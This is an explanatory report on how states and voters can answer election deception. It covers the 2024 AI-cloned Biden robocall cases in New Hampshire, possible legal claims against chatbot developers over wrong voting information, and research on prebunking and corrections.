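States don't need a deepfake law to prosecute or sue people who lie to voters. In January 2024, robocalls in New Hampshire used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the state's primary. Investigators and voters responded mainly with older laws on telephone calls and voter intimidation. They won fines, settlements and a court order, but a jury acquitted the man behind the calls. A suit against an AI developer over wrong voting information would be much harder, and no state appears to have filed one as of early December 2026.

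### Who can bring a case

Election officials usually refer suspected wrongdoing to the attorney general, but a few can go to court themselves. Maryland's election administrator, for example, can do so over false voting information. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, can fine callers and carriers. Voters and civic groups can sue if a law allows it and they can show they were harmed.

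An election office can still contribute a lot to someone else's case. It often hears from voters early, can confirm that a message is false, and can explain in court how the election works. It can also tell voters what evidence to keep, such as the time and caller ID number of a call, or a copy of a chatbot's answer.

### The calls and the first warning

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the New Hampshire calls in a few days. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he asked the company Voice Broadcasting on Friday, January 19, for a robocall that Sunday night. On Saturday he sent a script to a New Orleans magician, who used software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs to make the recording for $150. In it, a fake Biden voice told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election," falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting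 in the fall.

Kramer also had the calls display the phone number of a former state Democratic Party chair, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer later explained that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. on Sunday. The former chair got the first confused callback at about 6:17 p.m. and reported the calls to the attorney general's office the next morning.

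Voters had also begun complaining to the attorney general and the secretary of state on Sunday. On Monday, the attorney general's office published *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), in which it told voters to disregard the call and said they could vote in both elections. It also asked people who had received the call to email its date, time, origin and content. In *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*, Scanlan (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that he, the attorney general and the governor had quickly given voters a single message, helped by heavy press coverage.

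The warning was the only official action that came before the vote:

| Date | What happened | Time from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 21, 2024 | Voters receive the calls | 2 days before |
| January 22, 2024 | Attorney general warns voters | 1 day before |
| January 23, 2024 | Primary | |
| February 6, 2024 | State names the company that sent the calls | 2 weeks after |
| May 23, 2024 | State announces criminal charges | 4 months after |
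| August 21, 2024 | Carrier Lingo Telecom settles with the FCC for $1 million | 7 months after |
| September 26, 2024 | FCC fines Kramer $6 million | 8 months after |
| June 13, 2025 | Jury acquits Kramer | Almost 17 months after |
| November 20, 2025 | Voters win their civil suit | 22 months after |

Scanlan testified that it was hard to know whether the calls had kept anyone home. He noted that turnout was a record for a Democratic primary with an incumbent president running, but it could have been higher without the calls.

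### How investigators found Kramer

The calls could be traced even though they showed a false number, because carriers keep records of who handed them each call. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace them. The attorney general's office identified specific calls with help from call-monitoring services, then asked the Industry Traceback Group, a telephone industry body, to trace them. The trace led to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle many of the calls, and then to Life Corporation, which had sent them to Lingo. Life shared owners with Voice Broadcasting. In a response to an FCC subpoena dated February 7, Life identified Kramer as the client.

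The state had announced its findings about Life the day before, in *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). The attorney general ordered the company to stop violating state election law and issued subpoenas. Lingo had already suspended Life's service after learning of the investigation. The same day, the FCC warned that other carriers could block all of Lingo's traffic if it did not deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours. State officials have no similar power over AI developers.

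In its February update, the attorney general's office could not confirm press reports that the recording came from ElevenLabs. The FCC later concluded that it did, citing an analysis by the security company Pindrop and reporting by NBC News. But the criminal charges, the FCC's fines and the voters' suit targeted the people and companies behind the calls, not ElevenLabs. A case against a toolmaker would have needed evidence of its own misconduct, since people can clone voices for lawful purposes.

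### Fines under telephone law

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans sending false caller ID information with intent to defraud or cause harm. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It did not have to prove that any voter believed the message.

The fine did not depend on the use of AI. Inside Global Tech (2024) noted that the FCC had not accused Kramer or Lingo of breaking the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal robocall law. The FCC did not confirm that this law's limits on artificial voices cover AI clones until February 8, after the calls went out. Scanlan told the senators that "a live voice impersonator could have accomplished the same thing." New Hampshire's legislature was still considering a deepfake bill at the time.

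Lingo's settlement also required it to check its customers more carefully and follow strict rules on verifying caller ID. Those changes may matter more than the money, because they apply to anyone who later tries to use Lingo for false calls. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay his fine.

### The acquittal

In May 2024, the state charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, according to the attorney general's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). New Hampshire's voter suppression law covers anyone "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" by deceptive means. The trial combined charges from several counties, and by then Kramer faced 11 counts of each offense, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to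 creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so the main dispute at trial was whether the two laws applied. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the primary calendar, and Biden had not put his name on the ballot. Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was therefore a meaningless straw poll that the voter suppression law did not cover. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden was not a declared candidate and the message did not include his name. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

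The defense called Scanlan as a witness. Litterst quoted him in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial* explaining that the primary elects delegates to the national convention and that the national party decides whether to accept them. An election official's testimony can help a defendant if the case depends on an unusual feature of the election.

The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer wrote in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense, though a verdict does not include the jurors' reasons. The use of AI does not seem to have been the weak point in the state's case. To prevent the same defense, a legislature could specify that its voter suppression law covers any election the state holds, whether or not a political party recognizes the results.

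### The voters' suit

The League of Women Voters and three people who received the call sued Kramer, Lingo and Life in March 2024, and later added Voice Broadcasting as a defendant. The plaintiffs relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, two state laws on political calls, and Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which bans intimidating, threatening or coercing voters.

The voters won on all four claims. In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended awarding $7,500 to each of the three voters. The telephone law provided $500 and the two state laws $1,000 each, and the judge tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters recognized the call as fake and voted anyway. They still won because these laws punish attempts and set fixed damages, so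 they did not have to prove that the call kept them from voting. Kramer's criminal acquittal did not bar the civil claims, which require less proof.

But the result is a weaker precedent than it looks. Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court accepted the voters' factual claims as true. Courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under Section 11(b), and the magistrate judge assumed they could rather than deciding the question. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024) had argued in the case that Congress meant the provision to stop racist political violence, not partisan speech. The Justice Department had supported the voters' right to sue, according to the League of Women Voters.

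The three companies settled. Two of them, Life and Voice Broadcasting, agreed in May 2025 to a compliance plan to prevent similar calls. That November, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire approved the judgment against Kramer and permanently barred him from running such a scheme. His was an easier case because he had deliberately set out to deceive voters.

### Claims over a chatbot's wrong answer

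Suppose again that a chatbot gives October 12 as the registration deadline, when the real one is October 5. An attorney general who wanted to sue the developer would probably look first at state consumer protection laws, which generally ban deceptive business practices. Many of these laws don't require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone. The case would be strongest if the developer had broken a promise, for example by advertising official voting information when its own tests showed that the chatbot often got deadlines wrong. A single wrong date would be a much weaker basis for a suit, especially if the developer had warned users to check the chatbot's answers.

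Attorneys general have sued AI developers over other harms. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging deceptive practices and harm to Floridians. A similar suit over voting information would still need evidence about how the developer described its product to voters.

Negligence is a more natural claim for a voter than for the state. The voter would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused a harm that the law recognizes. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a federal court in Florida found it plausible that Character.AI owed a duty of care in a case over a minor's interactions with a chatbot. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI disputes that it had a duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

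Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a more similar case, in which a man says that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A voter could likewise say that a chatbot's wrong answer led them to miss a deadline. But courts usually expect a negligence claim to involve physical injury, damaged property or sometimes lost money, and a lost vote is none of these.

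Voter suppression laws are the least suited to chatbot errors. New Hampshire's law requires a knowing attempt to keep someone from voting, and a developer isn't attempting that when its chatbot mixes up two dates. If officials report the error and the developer ignores them, that helps prove the developer knew about it, but not that the developer wanted people to miss the election. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act also fits poorly, because an honest mistake about a date doesn't threaten or coerce anyone.

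An election official might sue for defamation if a chatbot falsely accuses them of rigging a count, and courts have already heard several defamation cases about AI. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue claims that Google's chatbot had falsely linked him to sexual assault and a white supremacist (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the judge applied ordinary defamation rules and put off the new questions about AI. But defamation law protects reputations, so it doesn't help a voter who was given the wrong deadline.

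### Whether Section 230 covers text a chatbot writes

A developer might argue that Section 230 blocks the whole suit because someone else supplied the content. The user supplies the content of an ordinary post. When a chatbot answers a user's question, websites may supply facts, but the developer's model writes the sentence with the wrong date.

Many lawyers think this makes the answer the developer's own content. Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense," according to Reason. The law professor Eugene Volokh took the same view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Even Altman told the Senate in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," Semafor reported.

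The argument for shielding developers from liability is that they can't predict every answer from the models they train, so a chatbot might count as a separate provider of information. Reason's article raises this possibility and its main problem, which is that a person harmed by a chatbot's false statement would have no one to hold responsible if the law shielded the developer and nobody can sue a chatbot.

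A developer would have a stronger Section 230 defense if its chatbot copied the wrong date from another website. An opinion piece in the Daily Journal by a lawyer for Starbuck argues that Section 230 should not protect a false claim that originated with the chatbot. But a wrong deadline may come from an old government page, as may have happened with Arizona's signature deadline, so an attorney general should check the state's own websites for the error before filing suit.

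Court decisions so far don't settle the question. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a federal court in California let claims proceed on the theory that Meta's AI advertising tools could make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this was an early ruling that does not bind other courts. According to Crowell & Moring, the same court held earlier, in *Ryan v. X Corp.*, that X did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts.

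The Character.AI case could have given a clearer answer. Semafor reported that the company had raised Section 230, but an expert told Fortune (2025) that it had not. Either way, the judge did not rule on Section 230. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that lawsuit and those of other families in January 2026, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026).

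Plaintiffs can also aim their claims at a product's design. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes social media litigation in which a judge distinguished decisions about what to publish, which Section 230 protects, from design choices such as beauty filters, which it does not protect. A state could similarly argue that a developer made a design choice when it let its chatbot answer questions about election deadlines without checking an official source. The developer would reply that the state is really complaining about the wrong date in the answer, which is content.

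Section 230 may also do less now to keep companies out of court. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the law is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued, Techdirt reported. Techdirt criticized the ruling because the law's main benefit had been ending weak cases early. The ruling could give states a better chance of getting a developer's internal records before a case ends.

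The First Amendment is a separate defense and just as unsettled. In declining to dismiss the Character.AI case, the judge wrote that the company's lawyers "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the software behind a chatbot.) The judge did not rule that chatbot answers never count as speech. The same defense is now at issue in a widow's suit against OpenAI over the Florida State shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

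### Proving fault and harm

The developer would probably point to its warnings that chatbots make mistakes. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI did this when the radio host Mark Walters sued it for defamation in Georgia, and it also argued that the person who prompted ChatGPT knew the chatbot's claims were false. The judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but OpenAI won in May 2025. The argument about what the user knew would be weaker against a voter, who asks about a deadline because they don't know it.

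In May 2026, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating untrue statements about two publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held that telling users to verify them did not remove Google's responsibility, according to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026). American courts don't have to follow that decision, but it shows how a judge could answer a defense based on such warnings.

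To prove fault, a state would need evidence of what the developer knew and when. A dated report from an election office that included the chatbot's wrong answer and the current statute would make it harder for the developer to claim ignorance. Company tests showing the same error would be stronger evidence. The chatbot's statements about its design are less reliable, although the judge in the Starbuck case declined to rule out such evidence before the two sides had exchanged records.

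Harm is harder to prove than in the robocall case, where phone records showed 9,581 calls. Only the developer knows how many people a chatbot misinformed. Suppose its records show that 10,000 people in the state asked about the registration deadline and 1,200 got the wrong date. Under a consumer protection law with a penalty for each violation, the state might be able to count each wrong answer as a violation. A negligence claim would require finding voters who relied on the date, missed the real deadline and would otherwise have voted. Matching private conversations to registration records could identify them, but it would seriously compromise their privacy.

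### What a court could do before election day

A judge can issue a temporary order within days in an emergency, but requests for one can easily fail, as happened in the New Hampshire suit. The voters asked for an order in April 2024 to protect the November election. In September, a magistrate judge recommended denying it, saying they lacked standing. The final denial came on March 27, 2025, nearly five months after the election, according to *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a case page by Free Speech For People, one of the groups representing the voters. By then the court had found that the voters had standing, but it ruled that they faced no immediate harm and that their request was too vague.

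A state suing a developer could avoid the second problem by asking for a precise order. An order to stop giving October 12 as the deadline is easy to understand and check, while an order to give accurate election information would leave the developer guessing what counts as a violation. The state would still have to show that it was likely to win, which is difficult when courts haven't settled the main defenses.

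Time may be a bigger obstacle. If a clerk noticed the error on September 28, the attorney general would have a week before the real deadline of October 5 to reproduce the error, prepare the case and get a hearing. Even an order on October 2 would give the developer only three days to act, and it would not reach people who had already received the wrong date. A cooperative developer could fix the answer sooner after a phone call, and the election office could publish the correct date the same day.

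A lawsuit is better suited to protecting the next election. A settlement could require a developer to test its voting answers before registration opens, respond to election offices' error reports within a day, and keep records of how many people received a wrong answer. A state that filed in early 2027 would have more than a year and a half before the 2028 presidential election. Starbuck's suit took nine months just to get past Google's motion to dismiss.

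## Corrections and voter education

An election office can answer a false claim publicly without a court order or a company's help. It can also prebunk false claims by explaining how voting works before anyone tries to mislead voters. Officials have exposed some fakes within hours, although copies usually kept circulating. In experiments, prebunking slightly reduced belief in false election claims. The most detailed of these experiments dealt with rumors of voter fraud, not deepfakes or chatbots' mistakes.

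### Two staged videos in 2024

On October 24, 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, a video spread on X that seemed to show a man opening mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and tearing up those marked for Donald Trump but not those for Kamala Harris. Residents complained, and a local police chief called the district attorney, Jennifer Schorn. Election officials and law enforcement debunked the video within three hours, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024).

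The county could answer quickly because it knew its own materials. Its real envelopes were a lighter green than those in the video, and matte rather than glossy. None of the envelopes in the video had a voter's return address. State law also bars officials from processing mail ballots before 7 a.m. on Election Day, so no election worker should have been opening them in October.

The next day, ODNI (2024), which oversees US intelligence agencies, attributed the video to Russian actors in a joint statement with the FBI and CISA. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, had linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staged videos. In CyberScoop's *Pennsylvania officials rebut false voter fraud claims from home and abroad* (2024), he said the operation had probably hired the man in the video from an immigrant community in St. Petersburg.

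The second video appeared on Thursday, October 31, five days before the election. In it, a man who claimed to be a Haitian immigrant said he had voted for Harris in Gwinnett County, Georgia, and was going to vote again in Fulton County. That night, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called the video false and asked Elon Musk and the heads of other platforms to take it down (Georgia Secretary of State, *Statement from Secretary Raffensperger*, 2024). ODNI, the FBI and CISA attributed the video to Russian influence actors on Friday.

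X said that posts of the Georgia video broke its rules and that it was taking action against those posts, according to Michigan Public's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024). It suspended one account that had shared the video. Facebook added labels with US intelligence officials' findings, but copies kept spreading.

Neither video seems to have needed AI. Raffensperger's office said everything in the Georgia video was fake, from the actors to the identification cards, which suggests it was staged. The Bucks County video used an actor and imitation ballots. An election office would have to answer an AI-made version in much the same way, by showing that the ballots or events were not real.

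### Whether the corrections worked

The corrections may have changed what some people posted. After officials debunked the Bucks County video, the X user who had made it popular deleted the original post and shared other people's posts calling it fake. The county's Republican committee and America PAC, the group Musk had founded to support Trump, both denounced the video as an attempt to scare voters away from mail ballots. People inclined to believe the video heard from their own side that it was fake, which may have persuaded them more than a statement from the county alone.

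In Georgia, it is harder to tell whether the official denial had any effect. In *A pro-Trump influencer says a Russian agent paid him $100*, Rosales and Murphy report that the man who first posted the video on X said a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him to share it. He deleted the post the next day. By then Raffensperger had denied the claim, federal agencies were investigating and reporters had begun asking questions, and any of these could have led him to delete it. The man told NPR that he didn't want to be liable for misinformation.

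Both videos had already reached large audiences. The Bucks County video was shared tens of thousands of times within hours, according to CyberScoop, and the South China Morning Post reported millions of views on X and other platforms. The CNN article by Rosales and Murphy gives two view counts for the Georgia post before its deletion, one above half a million and the other above 2.6 million. There seems to be no estimate of how many of those viewers later saw a correction or changed their minds because of it.

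Another false claim in Pennsylvania that week did not involve a fake video. On October 22, the founder of a pro-Trump canvassing group posted that nobody lived at an Erie address where 53 people were registered to vote. The address was a Benedictine monastery. Two days later the nuns replied that they did live there, and Pennsylvania's chief election official, Al Schmidt, publicly thanked them. The original post was still up when CyberScoop reported on it. In this case the nuns were the best source for a correction, and Schmidt helped most by drawing attention to their reply.

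### Fabricated content in the 2026 midterms

The best-documented fakes of the 2026 campaign targeted candidates rather than voting. In October, AI-made or AI-altered videos attacked two Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and James Talarico of Texas. The Brown video imitated a newscast and used the name and photograph of his former intern Haya Akbik. The Talarico video, presented as a former student's on-camera confession, falsely accused him of sexual assault and appeared a day after early voting opened in Texas, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

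Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, thought the people behind both videos had probably used AI. Linvill thought the videos were likely the work of Storm-1516. The Associated Press reported in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) that X had removed the first posts and suspended the users, but that copies were still online on October 27, some with hundreds of shares.

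Akbik and the real former student both said the claims were false. Neither video was about voting, so it would have been odd for an election official to correct them, and there is no report that one did.

Federal agencies also said less than in 2024 about who was responsible. CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the videos. Two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, told Politico that Russia was running a campaign to discredit candidates for Congress, according to Meduza's *Deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026). They may well have been right, but Republican voters can dismiss a warning from two Democrats about attacks on Democrats more easily than a joint statement from federal agencies.

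On Election Day, November 3, an account on X and Facebook falsely claimed that an FBI raid on a Houston storage locker had uncovered more than 20,000 fraudulent ballots, all for Democrats. The FBI told the fact-checking site Lead Stories the same day that "no election-related operation occurred." Lead Stories' *FBI Did NOT Find More Than 20,000 Fraudulent Ballots in Houston* (2026) traced the story to a self-described comedian whose accounts regularly publish satire but don't all carry a disclaimer.

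The post got nearly 10,000 shares, according to 央广网's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a Chinese state media report that quotes American broadcasters. One photograph showed a vehicle marked with the name of the FBI's Atlanta office, and another showed ballots from San Francisco. Harris County's election staff could have spotted those ballots as quickly as Bucks County spotted the wrong envelopes. It is unclear whether the post involved AI.

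| Case | When it spread | Who denied it | Federal response | What happened to the posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucks County, staged | October 24, 2024 | County officials, within three hours | Attributed to Russia the next day | User deleted the most popular post |
| Georgia, staged | October 31, 2024 | Secretary of state, the same night | Attributed to Russia the next day | User deleted the first post; copies spread |
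| Brown and Talarico, AI | October 2026 | People the videos misused | No reply from CISA to reporters | X removed the first posts; copies remained |
| Houston, false report | November 3, 2026 | FBI, the same day | Denied the raid | Still online when Lead Stories checked |

Two other cases were closer to an election office's daily work. Officials in Fulton County, Georgia, said voters had reported getting texts that falsely announced polling place changes and did not come from the county. Nobody knew who had sent the texts or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone, according to AP's *US Midterm Polls* (2026). In September, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Masked Police Officers Walking Around Polling Station* (2026) identified an AI-made video of officers watching people vote. The video could frighten someone into staying home, even though it did not give a wrong voting date or place.

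### What to put in a correction

People often keep relying on a false claim after reading a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A correction works better if it also explains what really happened, because a bare denial leaves a gap in the story. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that suggest this. In one, a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories when it gave them facts against their own arguments, but had no effect when it tried to persuade them without such facts.

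A rumor from Harris County shows how a correction can explain what happened as well as deny a false claim. On November 4, 2026, someone posted that his grandfather, who had died 16 years earlier, had received a text reminding him to vote. The post included a screenshot of the text and an obituary, so a denial that dead people were on the rolls would have sounded evasive. Fact-checkers looked up the registration and found that it belonged to a living voter in his forties with the same name, whose reminder had gone to the wrong phone.

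Officials sometimes have a reason to leave out details. Schorn would not describe how her office determined that the Bucks County video was fake, because she worried the next forger would learn from it. That concern is reasonable for details a forger could copy, such as the shade of an envelope. It applies much less to the law on when officials may open ballots, because processing mail ballots in October would be illegal however well a forger copied the envelope.

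Repeating a false claim to deny it also carries some risk, since people tend to find familiar statements more believable. Earlier studies suggested that a correction could even strengthen the false belief, but researchers have since questioned how often this happens. A cautious office can start with what is true. In the Fulton County case, the office could open with "Your polling place has not changed" and a link to the county's lookup tool, then mention the texts.

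### What states have told voters about AI

Several states have warned voters about AI before an election. New Mexico told voters in 2024 that "Seeing is no longer believing." Arizona ran training exercises that used deepfakes of officials. These exercises prepare the people who will have to respond to a fake, not the public. Reliable figures on the cost and reach of these efforts are hard to find, and it is unclear whether either state measured their effect.

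New Hampshire is still repeating the advice it gave after the 2024 Biden robocall. ABC News found that AI had led some officials elsewhere to spend more time explaining how elections work.

In October 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, warned voters not to rely on realistic images, audio or video for information about the election. She added that chatbots can give the wrong polling place, deadline or voting requirement, according to *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026).

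Voters have to do different things to follow the two halves of that warning. They can check a chatbot's answer about a deadline against the county's website in a minute, but they have no official page to check a video of masked officers at a polling station against unless an election office or a fact-checker has already written about it.

Some voters may turn to a chatbot for that second check, which could make things worse. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chatbots had the same trouble with AI-made audio and video as they had with pictures in the Brennan Center's tests. News outlets are safer but can be fooled too. Ahmed also describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some outlets published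 them. A warning to "verify" is therefore much more useful if it names the office or website to check.

Prebunking is more specific than a general warning. *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper, 2026) points out that false claims about elections tend to follow the same pattern every cycle. Officials can therefore prepare for many of them. In September 2024, for example, Bucks County could have told voters that nobody may process mail ballots before Election Day, even though it could not have known that someone would film a man tearing up ballots. Anyone who remembered this rule would have had a reason to doubt the video.

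### The largest experiment on prebunking

The best evidence on prebunking in an American election comes from *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 5,432 registered voters from the online panel of the polling firm YouGov. It ran from October 24 to November 4, 2024, in the last two weeks before the presidential election. From November 11 to 15, after the result was known, 4,385 of the participants answered a second survey.

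Each participant was randomly assigned a topic, either voting by noncitizens or errors in the voter rolls. One group then received prebunking, written by the AI model GPT-4o, that explained why rumors on that topic were misleading. The comparison group received AI-written material on something else, such as making a plan to vote. About 90% of participants got the material through a chatbot conversation, and the rest read an article.

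Everyone then read two published articles that promoted rumors on their topic. One such article described a lawsuit alleging that many noncitizens had registered in Arizona. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the rumors, from 0 to 10.

Both groups started at about 4.7. After reading the articles, the comparison group rose to roughly 4.9, while the group that received prebunking fell to about 4.6. The estimated effect was 0.32 points. In the second survey it was 0.20 points, with an uncertainty range of about 0.05 to 0.35. Some of the effect lasted at least a week, but the experiment can't show whether it lasted for months.

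The effect, a third of a point, was small. It was roughly 7% of the gap between Republicans, who averaged about 7.0 before the experiment, and Democrats, who averaged about 2.5. But it went in the same direction among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and it was enough to cancel out the influence of the two misleading articles.

Prebunking also reduced belief in rumors on the topic that participants had not been assigned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 in the second survey. This effect was larger than the one on the assigned topic, possibly because participants had just read two articles promoting the assigned rumors and none promoting the others. An office that explains one part of the process may not need a separate message for every rumor.

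Trust in elections changed less. Confidence that the national vote would be accurate rose by 0.16 points right after the prebunking, and by 0.25 among Republicans. In the second survey, researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Trump had won by then, and Republicans' confidence had shifted by about a full point relative to other voters, which obscured any effect of the prebunking. Participants' confidence in the count of their own ballots, or of ballots in their county, did not change significantly at any point. Prebunking national rumors will therefore probably not build trust in a county's own count.

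The articles worked about as well as the chatbot. Only 624 people were assigned to read one, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, it gives an election office little reason to pay for a chatbot when a web page may be enough. In earlier work, the same team found no evidence that AI-written prebunking was less effective than prebunking written by people. A small office could use AI to draft an explanation, as long as someone who knows the law checks every line.

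These results are probably close to the best an office could hope for. Participants saw the false claims only minutes after the prebunking, while a real voter might read an official explanation in September and hear the rumor in November. Some participants barely looked at the material, and the effects were larger among those who engaged with it. Linegar and colleagues did not measure whether anyone voted, shared a rumor or recognized a deepfake.

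### Other evidence on corrections, labels and lasting skills

Corrections of fraud claims have a mixed record. Some of the studies that Linegar and colleagues review found that contrary information hardly changed people's concerns about fraud, but a 2024 study by Lockhart and colleagues found that informational videos about slow vote counts reduced distrust of the results. Such a video would have been useful in Westchester County, New York, in November 2026, when a ballot scanner malfunction delayed the count and set off baseless theories that Democrats or their allies were suppressing Republican votes.

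Carey and colleagues found in experiments in the United States and Brazil that prebunking and corrections from credible sources each increased confidence in elections. Their results suggest that an office can use both, explaining the election process in September and asking a respected local Republican or Democrat to help correct a false claim in November.

Other research links states' voter education efforts with greater confidence in elections. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because states that educate voters well may also run elections well, and voters could be responding to shorter lines, for example.

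Labels on false stories reduce belief in them, though often only modestly, according to the research that Rani and colleagues summarize. An AI label, by contrast, tells people how an image was made, not whether it is true. The staged videos from Bucks County and Georgia would not have needed an AI label, but an honest photograph sharpened with AI might. If voters learn to treat the label as a sign of falsehood, they may also assume that unlabeled images are true.

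It would be better still if voters learned to spot fakes themselves, but the study by Rani and colleagues suggests that chatbots may be a poor way to teach them. For a month, 67 people judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or AI-made. They discussed their answers with a chatbot, which argued with them when they were wrong, and then judged new pairs alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it. But by the fourth week, their accuracy without help was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they had become worse at recognizing fakes.

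The participants may have come to rely on the chatbot instead of learning what to look for. The study was small, and each person judged only four new items in a session, so one mistake changed their score by 25 percentage points. It also tested a chatbot designed to persuade, not a class or a public campaign. In other research, teaching people to recognize faulty arguments or prompting them to think about accuracy has improved their judgment of news.

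### When a warning makes people doubt the truth

A campaign telling voters not to trust what they see may also make them doubt things that are real. Suppose 40% of voters believe a fake election video and 80% believe a genuine one, and a general warning about deepfakes lowers those figures to 30% and 70%. Voters would be no better at telling the two videos apart, and more of them would reject the real one, even though the state could truthfully report that belief in the fake had fallen by a quarter.

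Warnings about false messages could also make voters doubt true ones. When a burst pipe closes a polling place, the county has to convince voters that the change is real, often by text message or social media. People who have just read about false texts in Fulton County might ignore a true one. A politician caught on a real recording could also call it a deepfake, and voters who had been told to expect deepfakes might believe the claim.

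Specific prebunking should carry less of this risk. Learning that officials can't process mail ballots before Election Day gives a voter a reason to reject the Bucks County video, but not a genuine video of a broken scanner. To test its campaign, a state should therefore show people both real and fake items, and count the campaign as a success only if people get better at telling them apart.

Making voters more doubtful of chatbots does much less harm, because they can check an answer on one official page. In the earlier estimate for a county of 100,000 adults, about 384 people would get a wrong or outdated answer about how to vote. If a campaign persuaded a quarter of them to check, 96 would find the right information. People who had received a correct answer would lose a minute or two by checking.

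### Reaching the people most likely to be misled

Distrust of officials may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since prebunking worked among Republicans in the experiment even though they initially believed the rumors much more. But participants got it through a survey, not from their county election office. Someone who thinks the office rigs elections might reject the same explanation if the office sent it, or never open it. This is one reason the local Republican committee's help was so valuable in Bucks County.

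The other problem is that few people follow an election office. If everyone in a county read the office's explanation of mail voting, average belief in the rumors might fall by 0.32 points, as it did in the experiment. If only 5% read it and they responded the same way, the average would fall by 0.016 points, and better wording could not make up the difference.

An office can reach more people through the mail and local news they already get. The instructions sent with each mail ballot can explain when officials open the envelopes, which informs every mail voter, including those who would never visit the county's website. Local newspapers and radio stations can carry the same explanation. Before early voting starts, the office can also list phone numbers for reporters, party chairs and neighboring clerks, so that it can reach them quickly with a correction if a false video spreads.
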